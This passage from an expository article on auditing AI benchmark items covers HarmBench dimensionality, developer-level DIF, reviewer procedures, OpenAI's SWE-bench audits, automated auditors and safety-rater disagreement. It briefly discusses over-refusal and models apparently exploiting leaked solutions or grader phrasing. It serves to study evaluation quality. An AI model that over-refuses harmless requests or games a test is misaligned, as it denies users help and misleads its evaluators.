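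One reason is the small number of models. A large human examination may have tens of thousands of candidates, but AI benchmarks often have results for fewer than 100 models. Truong and colleagues had 41 for AIR-Bench. With 41 models, a sound item whose true correlation with the total is 0.2 will show a negative correlation by chance roughly one time in ten. If all 5,693 AIR-Bench prompts were like this, the developer would wrongly flag more than 500 of them. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, which is more than they had for AIR-Bench or ThaiExam.

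Many of the models are also closely related. The 81 models in the HarmBench data that Stewart and colleagues audited include DeepSeek-R1 twice, once with its reasoning hidden, and two Claude models, each with and without extended reasoning. If such near-copies share a quirk, it is counted several times, and the data contain less independent evidence than 81 unrelated models would provide.

Saturated items, which nearly every model passes, cause a different problem. If 49 out of 50 models pass an item, its correlation depends entirely on which model failed. If that model is one of the best, the correlation is negative, and a sound item is flagged as suspect because of a single odd reply. Saturation is common in safety testing. Three of the four HELM Safety datasets that test refusal of harmful requests have average pass rates between 92 and 94 percent, so Stewart and colleagues could do an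 item-level analysis only for HarmBench.

Finally, a safety test may measure behaviours that don't increase together. Suppose the invented refusal test has 80 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 80, and a model that complies with everything scores 20. Cautious models will therefore tend to have high totals but fail the harmless items, so all 20 harmless items may correlate negatively with the total score. A developer who removed every flagged item would delete them, even though they correctly detect excessive caution.

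Real benchmarks show the same conflict. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, models that rank higher on refusing harmful requests tend to rank lower on over-refusal tests, which penalize refusing harmless requests. Truong and colleagues also note that sound items can correlate negatively with each other if a benchmark measures several abilities.

### How many things HarmBench measures

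Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the results on HarmBench. They used 398 prompts: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 harmful requests placed in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They counted a reply as a pass only if both of HELM Safety's AI graders gave it full marks.

The researchers hid a fifth of the cells in the response matrix, fitted item response models to the rest, and used the models to predict the hidden results. If one tendency underlies the results, a model with a single θ for each AI system should predict about as well as one with several. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(P), where P is the predicted probability of the actual result. Lower is better, and always predicting 50 percent gives 0.693.

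The best one-dimensional model had a log-loss of 0.322. A model with a separate ability for each of the three kinds of prompt reduced this to 0.258, so the typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 72 to 77 percent. This gain was modest but appeared in all five random divisions of the data. A model with seven abilities, one for each topic such as cybercrime or harassment, had a log-loss of 0.255, hardly better than the model with three.

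Most of the separation seems to come from the copyright prompts. Ability on direct requests correlates at 0.785 with ability on requests in context, but at only 0.451 with ability on copyright prompts. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training. A model that never memorized the text may pass because it can't recite it, much as a model with poor Welsh may pass the translated padlock item.

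Without the copyright prompts, two abilities still predicted slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293). The researchers don't claim that this establishes two distinct tendencies.

There is also some reason to doubt the smaller gap, because it rests on a one-dimensional two-parameter model that performed strangely on the full data. Its log-loss there was 0.470, compared with 0.330 for the one-parameter model. The two-parameter model includes the one-parameter model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. The paper's fit statistics imply that it fits much worse, probably because the software failed to find a good solution. The main finding doesn't depend on this model, because the one-parameter versions also favour three abilities over one, with log-losses of 0.263 and 0.330 respectively.

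A copyright prompt in HarmBench may look suspicious simply because most of the other prompts test something else. Calculating the correlations separately within each kind of prompt would avoid many of these flags, though it leaves fewer items to compare.

### Comparing developers item by item

Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when groups matched on overall ability still pass an item at different rates. If one company's models pass the padlock item more often than another's, they may just be better at refusing. But if models of equal overall ability still differ between companies on this item, something else about the item may be involved, such as a grader that checks for a phrase one company's models tend to use.

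The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts the models into bands of similar ability and compares the two groups within each band. It then combines the comparisons into one odds ratio:

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

In each band, A and B are the first group's passes and failures, C and D are the second group's, and N is the number of models. A value of 1 means no difference. The following invented results are for one item and two companies, X and Y.

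| Ability band | X passes (A) | X fails (B) | Y passes (C) | Y fails (D) | Models (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Upper | 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The top of the fraction is 24/16 + 36/20 = 3.3 and the bottom is 8/16 + 12/20 = 1.1, so α is 3. The odds of passing are three times as high for X's models as for Y's models of similar ability. But if just two of Y's four failures in the upper band had been passes, α would fall to about 1.7.

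The real comparison was similarly small, with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models divided into three bands. Testing 398 items will also produce some large values by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 sets of results with no group differences, and flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded the largest value in 95 percent of the simulations. Thirteen items met this threshold. A second method, which didn't divide the models into bands, flagged 17.

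Nearly all the flags disappeared when the researchers matched models on their scores on the relevant kind of prompt instead of the whole test. The Mantel-Haenszel method then flagged one item and the second method flagged two. A likely explanation is that two models can reach the same total in different ways, one by doing well on copyright and the other by doing well on direct requests. Matching them on the total wrongly treats them as equals on every item.

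But narrower matching can also hide real differences. If a company trained its models heavily against cybercrime requests, their cybercrime scores would rise. Matching on those scores would compare them only with models that did equally well, which might hide the effect of the training. Stewart and colleagues make this point and don't conclude that the companies' models behave alike. When they matched by topic, two cybercrime items still had Mantel-Haenszel flags.

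They also compared models available only through their developers with openly available ones. The first group passed 78 percent of the items on average and the second 51 percent. No item exceeded the strict limit, so none stood out as unusually unfavourable to the openly available models.

### Choosing items by group difference

A simpler approach is to skip the matching and prefer items that both groups pass at similar rates. American testers tried this because of a lawsuit over an examination for insurance agents. The Golden Rule Insurance Company and several individuals sued the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produced the examination, and the Illinois insurance director, claiming that the examination unfairly excluded Black candidates. The parties settled after eight years, with an agreement that was to last seven years and included no admission of guilt (Toch, 1984, *Test Organization,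 Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*).

Under the settlement, ETS had to divide the questions on each topic into two groups. A question belonged in the preferred group if at least 40 percent of Black candidates, of White candidates and of all candidates answered it correctly, and if the Black and White rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points. ETS had to use the questions with the smallest differences first, and could use the other group only when the preferred one ran out.

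Shapiro and colleagues defend the rule, but they are not neutral, since Shapiro advised Golden Rule in the case and the other two were partners in the law firm that represented it. They argue that if two questions cover the same topic equally well, it is fairer to use the one with the smaller racial difference in results. ETS selected questions separately within each topic, so the examination still covered the same material. Shapiro and colleagues report that the gap in passing rates shrank significantly between 1985 and 1987, even though ETS apparently gave other criteria priority. ETS's lawyer had objected in 1984 that a difference in results does not by itself show bias.

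If the groups really do differ in what the test measures, the rule can favour items that measure it less well, as the two-parameter model shows. Suppose one group has a θ of 0.5, the other has −0.5, and an item has a difficulty of 0. If the item's discrimination is 2, the groups pass it 73 and 27 percent of the time, a difference of 46 points, and the rule puts it in the second group of items. If its discrimination is 0.5, they pass it 56 and 44 percent of the time, and the rule prefers it. The rule also favours very easy items, because nearly everyone in both groups passes them.

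This fits the findings of *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987), which applied the procedure to questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used in American university admissions. The paper found the procedure ineffective at detecting biased items and warned that it could make tests less reliable and less valid.

The rule would be worse for a safety benchmark, which is partly meant to find real differences between developers. Preferring items that closed and open models pass equally often would remove much of the evidence for the 27-point gap on HarmBench, to the benefit of the company with the less safe models.

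Still, Shapiro and colleagues raise a good objection to the usual alternatives. They imagine a test of 100 items, of which 80 are fair and 20 favour group A. The 20 biased items will tend to have the highest correlations with the total score, because the bias affects both the items and the total. A developer who keeps the items with the highest correlations will make each new version more biased. DIF methods don't fully solve this, because they match people on a score from the same test. They can find items that are more biased than the rest, but not a bias that all the items share.

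An AI benchmark could easily have such a bias. If the same grader rewards the phrase "I can't" on every item, models that use the phrase get higher totals, and scores on the items correlate well with one another. Matching models on their totals then compares models that benefited equally, so the biased items may not stand out. The developer needs evidence from outside the benchmark to find the problem.

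### Whether tests of the same concept agree

Other benchmarks can provide some of that evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. It left out four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four whose results depended too heavily on answer format.

Tests of a capability such as reasoning or knowledge generally agreed with one another, but safety tests often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had near-zero or negative correlations. The researchers don't take this as proof that the tests are badly made, since "bias" may cover several largely unrelated behaviours. But a company could look safer or less safe depending on which test of the same concept it reports.

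In one analysis, two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used an AI model as the grader, but testing the same concept did not make agreement more likely. When the researchers separated multiple-choice questions from free responses marked by exact match, a shared concept helped predict agreement, but only about half as strongly as a shared format. Some of the agreement between safety tests may therefore come from their graders.

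The comparison can also expose a benchmark whose items all share a problem. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, when the passage says only that they often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and both errors lower the accuracy score equally. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model, so an improvement in reasoning could look like a reduction in bias.

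## Reviewing suspect items with experts and AI systems

Reviewers of flagged items tend to agree with the first verdict they see and to look for errors where they expect them. Most review rules guard against one of these habits.

### What the reviewer sees, and when

A careful reviewer of the padlock item first decides which replies she would accept, then opens the key and the grader, as in expert checks before release. She looks at the models' replies and the item's correlation last, because someone who already knows that the correlation is −0.67 may keep looking until she finds a flaw.

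In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit, the engineers who reviewed programming tasks followed part of this order. They judged each task from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the results of an automated screen. But a reviewer who sees the solution from the start can easily miss something left out of the problem statement.

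Annotators for *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two logic datasets, never saw the outputs of the models under test, so those outputs couldn't bias them towards one model's way of reasoning. However, reviewers who don't see outputs will miss some grader errors, such as rejecting the answer "$4.00".

A reviewer can also lack information that the labels depend on. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) had Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, judge replies from 44 benchmarks of alignment failures. Their audit of the labels, prompted largely by Jev's confident disagreements, singled out eight benchmarks. In four of them, the rule or AI judge that produced the labels had a defect. The other four came from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which models can gain by behaving unethically. Its labels depend on notes about the consequences of each choice, which Jev hadn't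 received. Jev's disagreements there were therefore not evidence that the labels were wrong, and a human expert without the notes could have made the same mistake.

### Combining several verdicts

Reviewers should judge each item alone before discussing it, because discussion may leave five opinions little more informative than one. Someone also has to decide in advance how many objections it takes to reject an item. Suppose each of three reviewers spots a flawed item 70 percent of the time and wrongly objects to a sound one 15 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

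| Rule for rejecting an item | Flawed items rejected | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer objects | 97% | 39% |
| At least two object | 78% | 6% |
| All three object | 34% | 0.3% |

OpenAI built a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model gets a real bug report from an open-source project and hidden tests check its fix. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the description was and how unfairly the tests rejected valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if it received a single rating of 2 or 3. The review removed 68.3 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI acknowledges that the review was probably overzealous.

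Losing some sound items is acceptable when a developer is choosing from a large pool. In a safety test already in use, removing a sound item changes a score that people have relied on, so it is probably better to decide by majority vote and send close cases to another reviewer.

Reviewers also need to agree on what the ratings mean. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) has the reviewer imagine giving only the prompt to five experienced developers and ask whether most would produce something the tests accept. If they would understand the task but find it difficult, the severity is 0. If some would interpret the prompt as expected and others would choose another reasonable interpretation, it is 1, a minor flaw. If no amount of expertise could make up for what the prompt leaves out, it is 2, a major flaw. The padlock item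 has at least a minor flaw, because its answer key fails people who would ask whether the neighbour had agreed.

A fixed list of flaw types stops reviewers from recording only what they happen to notice. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, checked every benchmark for the same 15 failure modes, 120 checks in all. It recorded whether each failure was present separately from how much it changed the scores, so that failures stayed in the results even when nobody could reconstruct the original settings and measure the effect.

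Finally, the reviewer writes down the reason for the verdict and the evidence for it. The next person can check a specific reason, such as "the key belongs to the next row of the file", in a minute, but has to start again if the note is only "bad item". Reviewers can do more than keep or delete an item. For *AgentAuditor* (2025), which covers the safety of AI agents, experts discarded records with irreparable logical flaws, repaired minor defects, and kept good records whose safety was unclear, labelling them "ambiguous".

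### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, has 731 public tasks. OpenAI reports that leading models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The company uses such scores in deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking and guarding against catastrophic risks from its models. In 2024 it used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the framework's "Medium" level of risk from model autonomy. A task that rejects correct work can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is.

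For the July 2026 audit, OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents ran tests, read the surrounding code and studied failed attempts. After several independent repeats, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

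The audit sorts the flaws into four main types. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts customer records by date.

- Overly strict tests look for a function named "order_by_date", although the prompt never gives a name.
- An underspecified prompt doesn't mention that the tests expect undated records to go last.
- Low-coverage tests use only records that are already in order, so a function that does nothing passes.
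- A misleading prompt asks for the oldest records first when the tests expect the newest.

Low-coverage tests let bad solutions pass, while the other flaws mostly make good solutions fail.

OpenAI also reports that, where the agent-assisted review assigned a type of flaw, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it in 74 percent of cases. This figure measures agreement on the type of flaw, not on whether a task was broken. The engineers often chose several types for one task, so they also reported problems that the agent-assisted review had not.

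The largest difference was in low-coverage tests, which the engineers selected as the most common issue for 9.4 percent of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1 percent (about 30 tasks) in the agent-assisted review. If the engineers were right, the agents tended to miss the flaw that makes models look better than they are.

OpenAI concludes that the agent-assisted review was conservative. But the engineers may have been too ready to find fault, since they reviewed only tasks that the filter had already flagged. "Not broken" was not the most common human label for any flagged task, yet by the engineers' final count, 37 of the 286 were not broken. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Mixing in some of the 445 unflagged tasks would have shown how often the engineers called an apparently sound task broken, and given some idea of how many flaws the filter missed.

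A model can sometimes pass a broken task. A pass rate of 80.3 percent means about 587 passes. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low-coverage tests could explain many of these passes, but probably not all. In the rest, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or been trained on the published solution.

### The earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified

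OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro only five months earlier, and it withdrew the recommendation after the July audit. The recommendation appeared in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks that had survived the 2024 review. These were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found flaws in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent).

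In 49 of these tasks, the tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called "get_annotation" that the description never mentioned. A working solution with any other function name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, one code change had fixed three problems and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

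OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 tasks had a flaw, the overall share would be 16 percent. The engineers were also unlikely to find low-coverage tests, which let incorrect solutions pass, because the audit left out the tasks that o3 passed consistently. OpenAI's February breakdown has no category for this flaw, but the July audit lists it as one of the four main types.

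All 82 flawed tasks had passed the 2024 review, which removed a task if any of three developers raised a severe objection. Some developers may have noticed the problems and rated them minor. But reviewers tend to miss the same things, so the table's figures, which assume independent reviewers, are too optimistic. Someone reading the tests can easily overlook that "get_annotation" is missing from the description, but the omission is obvious when many attempts fail with the same import error.

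Tests that require details missing from the task description can also let a model that has seen a leaked solution beat an equally capable model that hasn't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it referred to a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, and placed it in about the right release of the software.

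### Choosing which items to review

Reviewing only the items a model failed makes its score less accurate if enough of its passes are also wrong. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 items, and 10 percent of its passes and 10 percent of its failures are scored wrongly. Then 40 passes should be failures and 10 failures should be passes, so the correct score is 370. If reviewers check only the failures and find every error there, they raise the score from 400 to 410, which is further from 370.

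| Items reviewed | Corrected passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 80% |
| Failures only | 410 | 82% |
| Passes only | 360 | 72% |
| Everything | 370 | 74% |

Reviewing only the failures raises the score from 80 to 82 percent, further from the correct 74 percent, even though all ten corrections are right.

In general, if S is the original score, f is the share of failures that should be passes and g is the share of passes that should be failures, then

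Corrected score = S + f(1 − S) − gS

Reviewing only failures leaves out the last term. If g is 10 percent, the resulting error is 2 percentage points for a model that scores 20 percent and 8 points for one that scores 80 percent, so the error grows as models improve.

A model looks safer than it should if reviewers check only its failures in a refusal test, or only its passes in a test of dangerous capability. OpenAI's February audit looked mainly at failures, but the company used it to abandon the benchmark, not to calculate a corrected score. Removing just the 82 flawed tasks and recalculating the results would be the mistake shown in the table.

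Reviewing the items that models get wrong is still common because it finds flaws quickly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images for testing computer vision. For the five most accurate models, between 42 and 48 percent of the errors under the original labels were on images that an existing relabelling or a pair of judges had marked as mislabelled.

Reviewing a random sample of passes along with the failures removes most of the bias for modest extra work. In the example, a reviewer could check all 100 failures and 100 randomly chosen passes. She would expect to find about 10 undeserved passes in the sample, which gives an estimate of 40 among all 400 passes. The corrected score is then about 74 percent, plus or minus roughly 4 points, and the misleading 82 percent is well outside that range. This takes 200 reviews instead of 500.

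*CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for judging whether content violates a safety policy, has a similar problem with safety labels. The paper audited existing datasets, concentrating on cases where the system reported a violation and the dataset's label disagreed. It changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with the system's reasoning. The rate of changed labels was 14.67 percent for BeaverTails and 14.44 percent for ToxicChat.

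The unanimity rule makes the individual changes more credible, but the auditors judged CourtGuard's reasoning instead of labelling the content without seeing it. They also paid little attention to labels that matched CourtGuard's, or to content labelled harmful that CourtGuard didn't classify as harmful, so the results can't show how many labels are wrong overall. Each change also makes a label match CourtGuard's, so CourtGuard will score better on the revised labels.

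### Auditing every item with an AI system

Reviewing every item removes the need to choose which ones to check, but it is usually too expensive with human experts. Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit to review every item with AI agents running Claude Opus 4.7, at an average cost of about 60 cents per task. One agent collects the prompt, answer, files and scoring code. Another checks them against a fixed rubric and reports each flaw's type and severity, the files that show it and a suggested fix.

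For example, in one task from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, an agent must run an old version of Windows in an emulator and let other programs control the keyboard. The emulator offers several ways to do this, but the test accepts only a connection at one file path, which the prompt doesn't give. The auditing agent reported a major flaw, a human reviewer agreed, and the benchmark's maintainers had independently written a fix.

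Wang and colleagues ran the system on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major flaws in 25.7 percent of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1 percent.

Human reviewers checked 56 of the auditor's major findings from 12 benchmarks to measure its precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. They fully confirmed 73 percent, or 91 percent if partly correct findings count. Because the sample is small, the true rate of full confirmation could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 83 percent. Reviewers fully confirmed 63 percent of 30 minor findings. The auditor did better when it could also read records of agents attempting the tasks, with reviewers fully confirming 92 percent of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified.

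The auditor also misses some flaws, which precision doesn't measure. Of the 21 flaws that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had fixed without seeing the auditor's results, it fully identified 14, or 17 counting partial matches. A clean result from the auditor is therefore weak evidence that an item is sound.

An auditor given records of failed attempts might also blame the task for every failure. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the auditor also flagged tasks the agents had passed, so its findings don't simply repeat the score.

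Auto Benchmark Audit found major flaws in 85 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks and only minor flaws in another 142. The total of 227 lies between the counts of 200 and 249 from OpenAI's reviews, though the reviews may not have flagged the same tasks. The share of items an audit reports as "broken" depends heavily on how serious a flaw must be to count. In this audit, the share is 12 percent if only major flaws count and 31 percent if minor ones are included.

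### Audits of safety datasets

The Auto Benchmark Audit found major flaws in 42.2 percent of 3,900 safety and alignment tasks, its worst result for any field. About half of the problems in that field concerned scoring, such as unreliable AI judges. But none of the 12 benchmarks in the precision check covered safety, so the check's 73 percent result may not hold for safety benchmarks.

Some of the datasets in this group also seem unsuited to the rubric. The auditor reported major flaws in 197 of 200 tasks from BenchmarkCards, which is a collection of documentation about other benchmarks. It also flagged nearly every task in BenchRisk, which assesses the reliability of benchmarks, and PrefCleanBench, which compares ways of cleaning training data. Without these three, the share of tasks with major flaws falls to just under 37 percent. The average is still a poor guide to any particular safety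 benchmark, since the auditor found major flaws in only 6 of 200 tasks from SAGE-Eval and 8 of 110 from OS-Harm.

People have occasionally reviewed a whole safety dataset by hand. *ATBench* (2026) contains records of AI agents' actions, which a model must classify as safe or unsafe. After automated filtering, five graduate students from the project with experience in agent safety audited the entire release. They changed only five verdicts, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe.

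This is encouraging, but the students helped write the dataset paper, and they checked whether each record supported its existing label instead of labelling it from scratch. *ATBench* describes the audit as a correction pass, not a study of agreement between reviewers, so it doesn't estimate how many errors the students missed.

### Errors in the audit itself

Auditors can also test a benchmark by editing its items and checking whether the scores respond as they should. Changing "my neighbour's shed" to "my shed" in the padlock prompt should affect whether a model refuses, but putting the prompt in capital letters shouldn't. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tried this on five safety benchmarks with two small open models, Qwen and Mistral, and found five kinds of error in their own audit.

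The first was that some edits never reached the model. The program saved new labels for the answer options in a field that the scoring code didn't read. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and on BBQ, none of the label changes altered the prompt that the program scored, so a reader would have concluded that the models were perfectly stable.

Another problem was that the program that extracted answers from replies could read only 44 percent of Qwen's answers on TruthfulQA and counted the rest as wrong. An edit that changed only the style of a reply could therefore change the score.

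The scoring sometimes departed from the benchmarks' rules. CrowS-Pairs pairs a more stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one, and the audit program treated the more stereotypical sentence as the correct answer. Mistral's score of 99 percent therefore meant that it nearly always preferred the stereotype, although the score looked like excellent fairness. On TruthfulQA, the program listed the correct answers first, and Qwen got a perfect score in an early run.

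The fourth error was that Li and colleagues' old code treated the scores before and after an edit as unrelated when estimating the uncertainty of the edit's effect. The auditor should instead compare each item's score before and after the edit. Suppose there are 200 items, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the scores before and after the edit have a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the average change is 0.5 × √(2(1 − 0.9)/200), or 1.6 percentage points. Ignoring the pairing raises it to 0.5 × √(2/200), or 5 points, so a real drop of 4 points would look like noise. Li and colleagues have no direct before-and-after comparison for this error and rely mainly on the statistical argument.

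Finally, a score can remain ambiguous even after the code is corrected. On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when the question swaps one social group for another. Qwen's score didn't change at all, which could mean that it is perfectly fair or that it didn't understand the questions. It may not have understood them, since it answered only 34 percent of three-option questions correctly, about the same as random guessing.

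Li and colleagues introduced one of the errors themselves while making a repair. Their new scoring code for ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic language, checked only the model's 50 most likely next words or word fragments. The two possible labels were usually not among them, so the code defaulted to the more common label. As a result, changes in formatting appeared to have no effect at all. The researchers noticed the error only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

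The case study can't show how common such errors are, because it covers only one audit program and 200 items from each benchmark. None of its ten model-benchmark pairs passed all six proposed checks, but this is not evidence against the benchmarks, because two of the checks were not yet fully in place.

Li and colleagues propose that auditors publish a log of every error they find in their own work, including what the wrong result looked like, whether a repair caused it and how far the correction moved the score. This log would cover only errors that somebody noticed. To look for others, an auditor can run the program on items whose flaws are already known. OpenAI did this with people in 2024, requiring every prospective reviewer to pass a test based on 50 tasks that its engineers had labelled by hand.

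## Items whose correct answer or scoring rule is in dispute

A reviewer can prove that the padlock item's answer key belongs to the next row of the file, but rechecking the item won't settle whether a chatbot should explain the shackle trick to someone outside a neighbour's shed. People who agree on every fact of the case can still disagree about that.

### Telling errors from disagreements

One way to sort disputes is to ask each side what evidence would change its mind. If both name the same textbook or log file, someone should check it. If neither can name any evidence, the test developer has to choose the answer key and take responsibility for it. Safety benchmarks face disputes of this second kind more than most benchmarks do because they are normative, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* puts it. They judge a model's potential to cause harm as well as how well it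 performs a task.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the second group further. In some cases the written policy is vague, and its owner can clarify it. In others, the people labelling the replies disagree about what is harmful, and clearer wording won't change their views. Both differ from plain mistakes, such as labelling the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness and differences in values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means taking a side.

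Researchers found disputed items in DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that a large and varied group of people rated for safety. For each rater, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted when that person would call a reply unsafe, and then compared the lists. One disagreement was over replies to harmful statements, where the chatbot sometimes changed the subject without refusing or objecting. The experts' answer key counts such replies as safe, but some raters thought the chatbot had tacitly accepted what the user said. The policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough.

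In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated raters as a group labelled unsafe and raters with a high-school education or less labelled safe. If an over-refusal test asked what to drink for a cough, its key would presumably be "answer", and a model that only told the user to see a doctor would lose the point. But anyone who regards suggesting tea as medical advice would say that the model was right.

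In the honesty example, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The disagreement is about whether an honest chatbot must correct a false belief or need only avoid endorsing it, which facts about the Earth's shape can't settle.

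### Disputed stereotypes

Tests of social bias have had this problem for years. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) is an early item-level critique of four benchmarks built from pairs of contrasting sentences. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs score a language model on which sentence it treats as more probable, while WinoBias and Winogender score it on whom it takes a pronoun to refer to. The paper uses a method from the social sciences to examine how each benchmark defines a stereotype and whether its sentence pairs capture that definition. It often finds no clear statement of what the benchmark measures, and it lists problems ranging from faulty wording to pairs where it is unclear which stereotype, if any, is at stake.

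Suppose a benchmark contrasts "Norwegians eat a lot of salmon" with "Bolivians eat a lot of salmon". If only one sentence has a grammatical mistake, the mistake may affect the probabilities a model assigns, and an editor can correct it. But a model may also assign the first sentence a higher probability only because Norwegians eat more salmon. Somebody then has to decide whether associating Norwegians with salmon is a stereotype, and whether it harms anyone.

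BBQ, which appeared soon afterwards, handles some of these problems better. Its developers linked the stereotypes they tested to published evidence that people hold them. They also wrote each question in two versions, one with too little information to answer it and one with enough. A critic can look up the evidence for an item, but deciding which stereotypes and groups matter is still a judgement. RedditBias, for example, concentrates on groups that are frequent targets of online harassment. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) recommends treating the dataset as a stress test, not as representative of the population. This is sensible advice, but a company whose model scores badly may well question the choice of groups.

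### How far raters differ

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest measure of how much the choice of rater matters. Its main set has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The same 104 people in the United States rated every conversation on 16 safety questions, not counting 19 raters whom the researchers removed for poor work. A "yes" to any question made that person's overall verdict "unsafe". About a third of the verdicts were "unsafe", just over 60 percent were "safe", and the rest were "unsure".

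In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority label in 34 percent of cases. In 30 percent of the conversations, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and the reverse was true in 4 percent. Changing the answer key from the experts' labels to the crowd's would cut the share of unsafe conversations by 26 percentage points, even though the chatbot stayed the same. These experts write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may have applied distinctions that the public doesn't know or doesn't share.

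Most of the examples from Oesterling and colleagues show the rarer kind of disagreement, in which raters are stricter than experts. Their fitted rules can only add reasons to call a reply unsafe, so the method explains strict raters better than lenient ones. Oesterling and colleagues also describe the data as having 123 raters, the number before Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of them, so some of the apparent misunderstandings may have come from people who weren't paying attention.

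*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that safety ratings did not clearly vary by ethnicity alone or by gender alone once the other characteristics were held constant, but that the combination of the two mattered more. Among Asian raters, women reported fewer risks than men, while among White and South Asian raters, women reported more. Comparing all women with all men would partly average out these opposing differences.

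Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured similar differences for AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 prompts and the resulting images. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White one, and 0.503 for a rater from the youngest generation compared with one from the oldest. When raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image, the gender and ethnicity figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

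Those gaps are small, but overall agreement among the raters was only 0.24, where chance would give 0, so most of the disagreement must be between people in the same group. The researchers deliberately chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about, so agreement on an ordinary set would be higher. Small gaps between groups can still change verdicts. For example, in simulations with panels of five, the South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 of the 450 bias items that panels of everyone else passed.

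A plain count of votes can't show whether a disagreement follows group lines. Suppose six of ten raters call a reply unsafe, and the ten consist of two groups of five. The split might be three in each group, or five in one group and one in the other. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) uses a measure for a model's safety scores that works equally well for people:

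DS = (1/K) Σ (s̄ₖ − s̄)²

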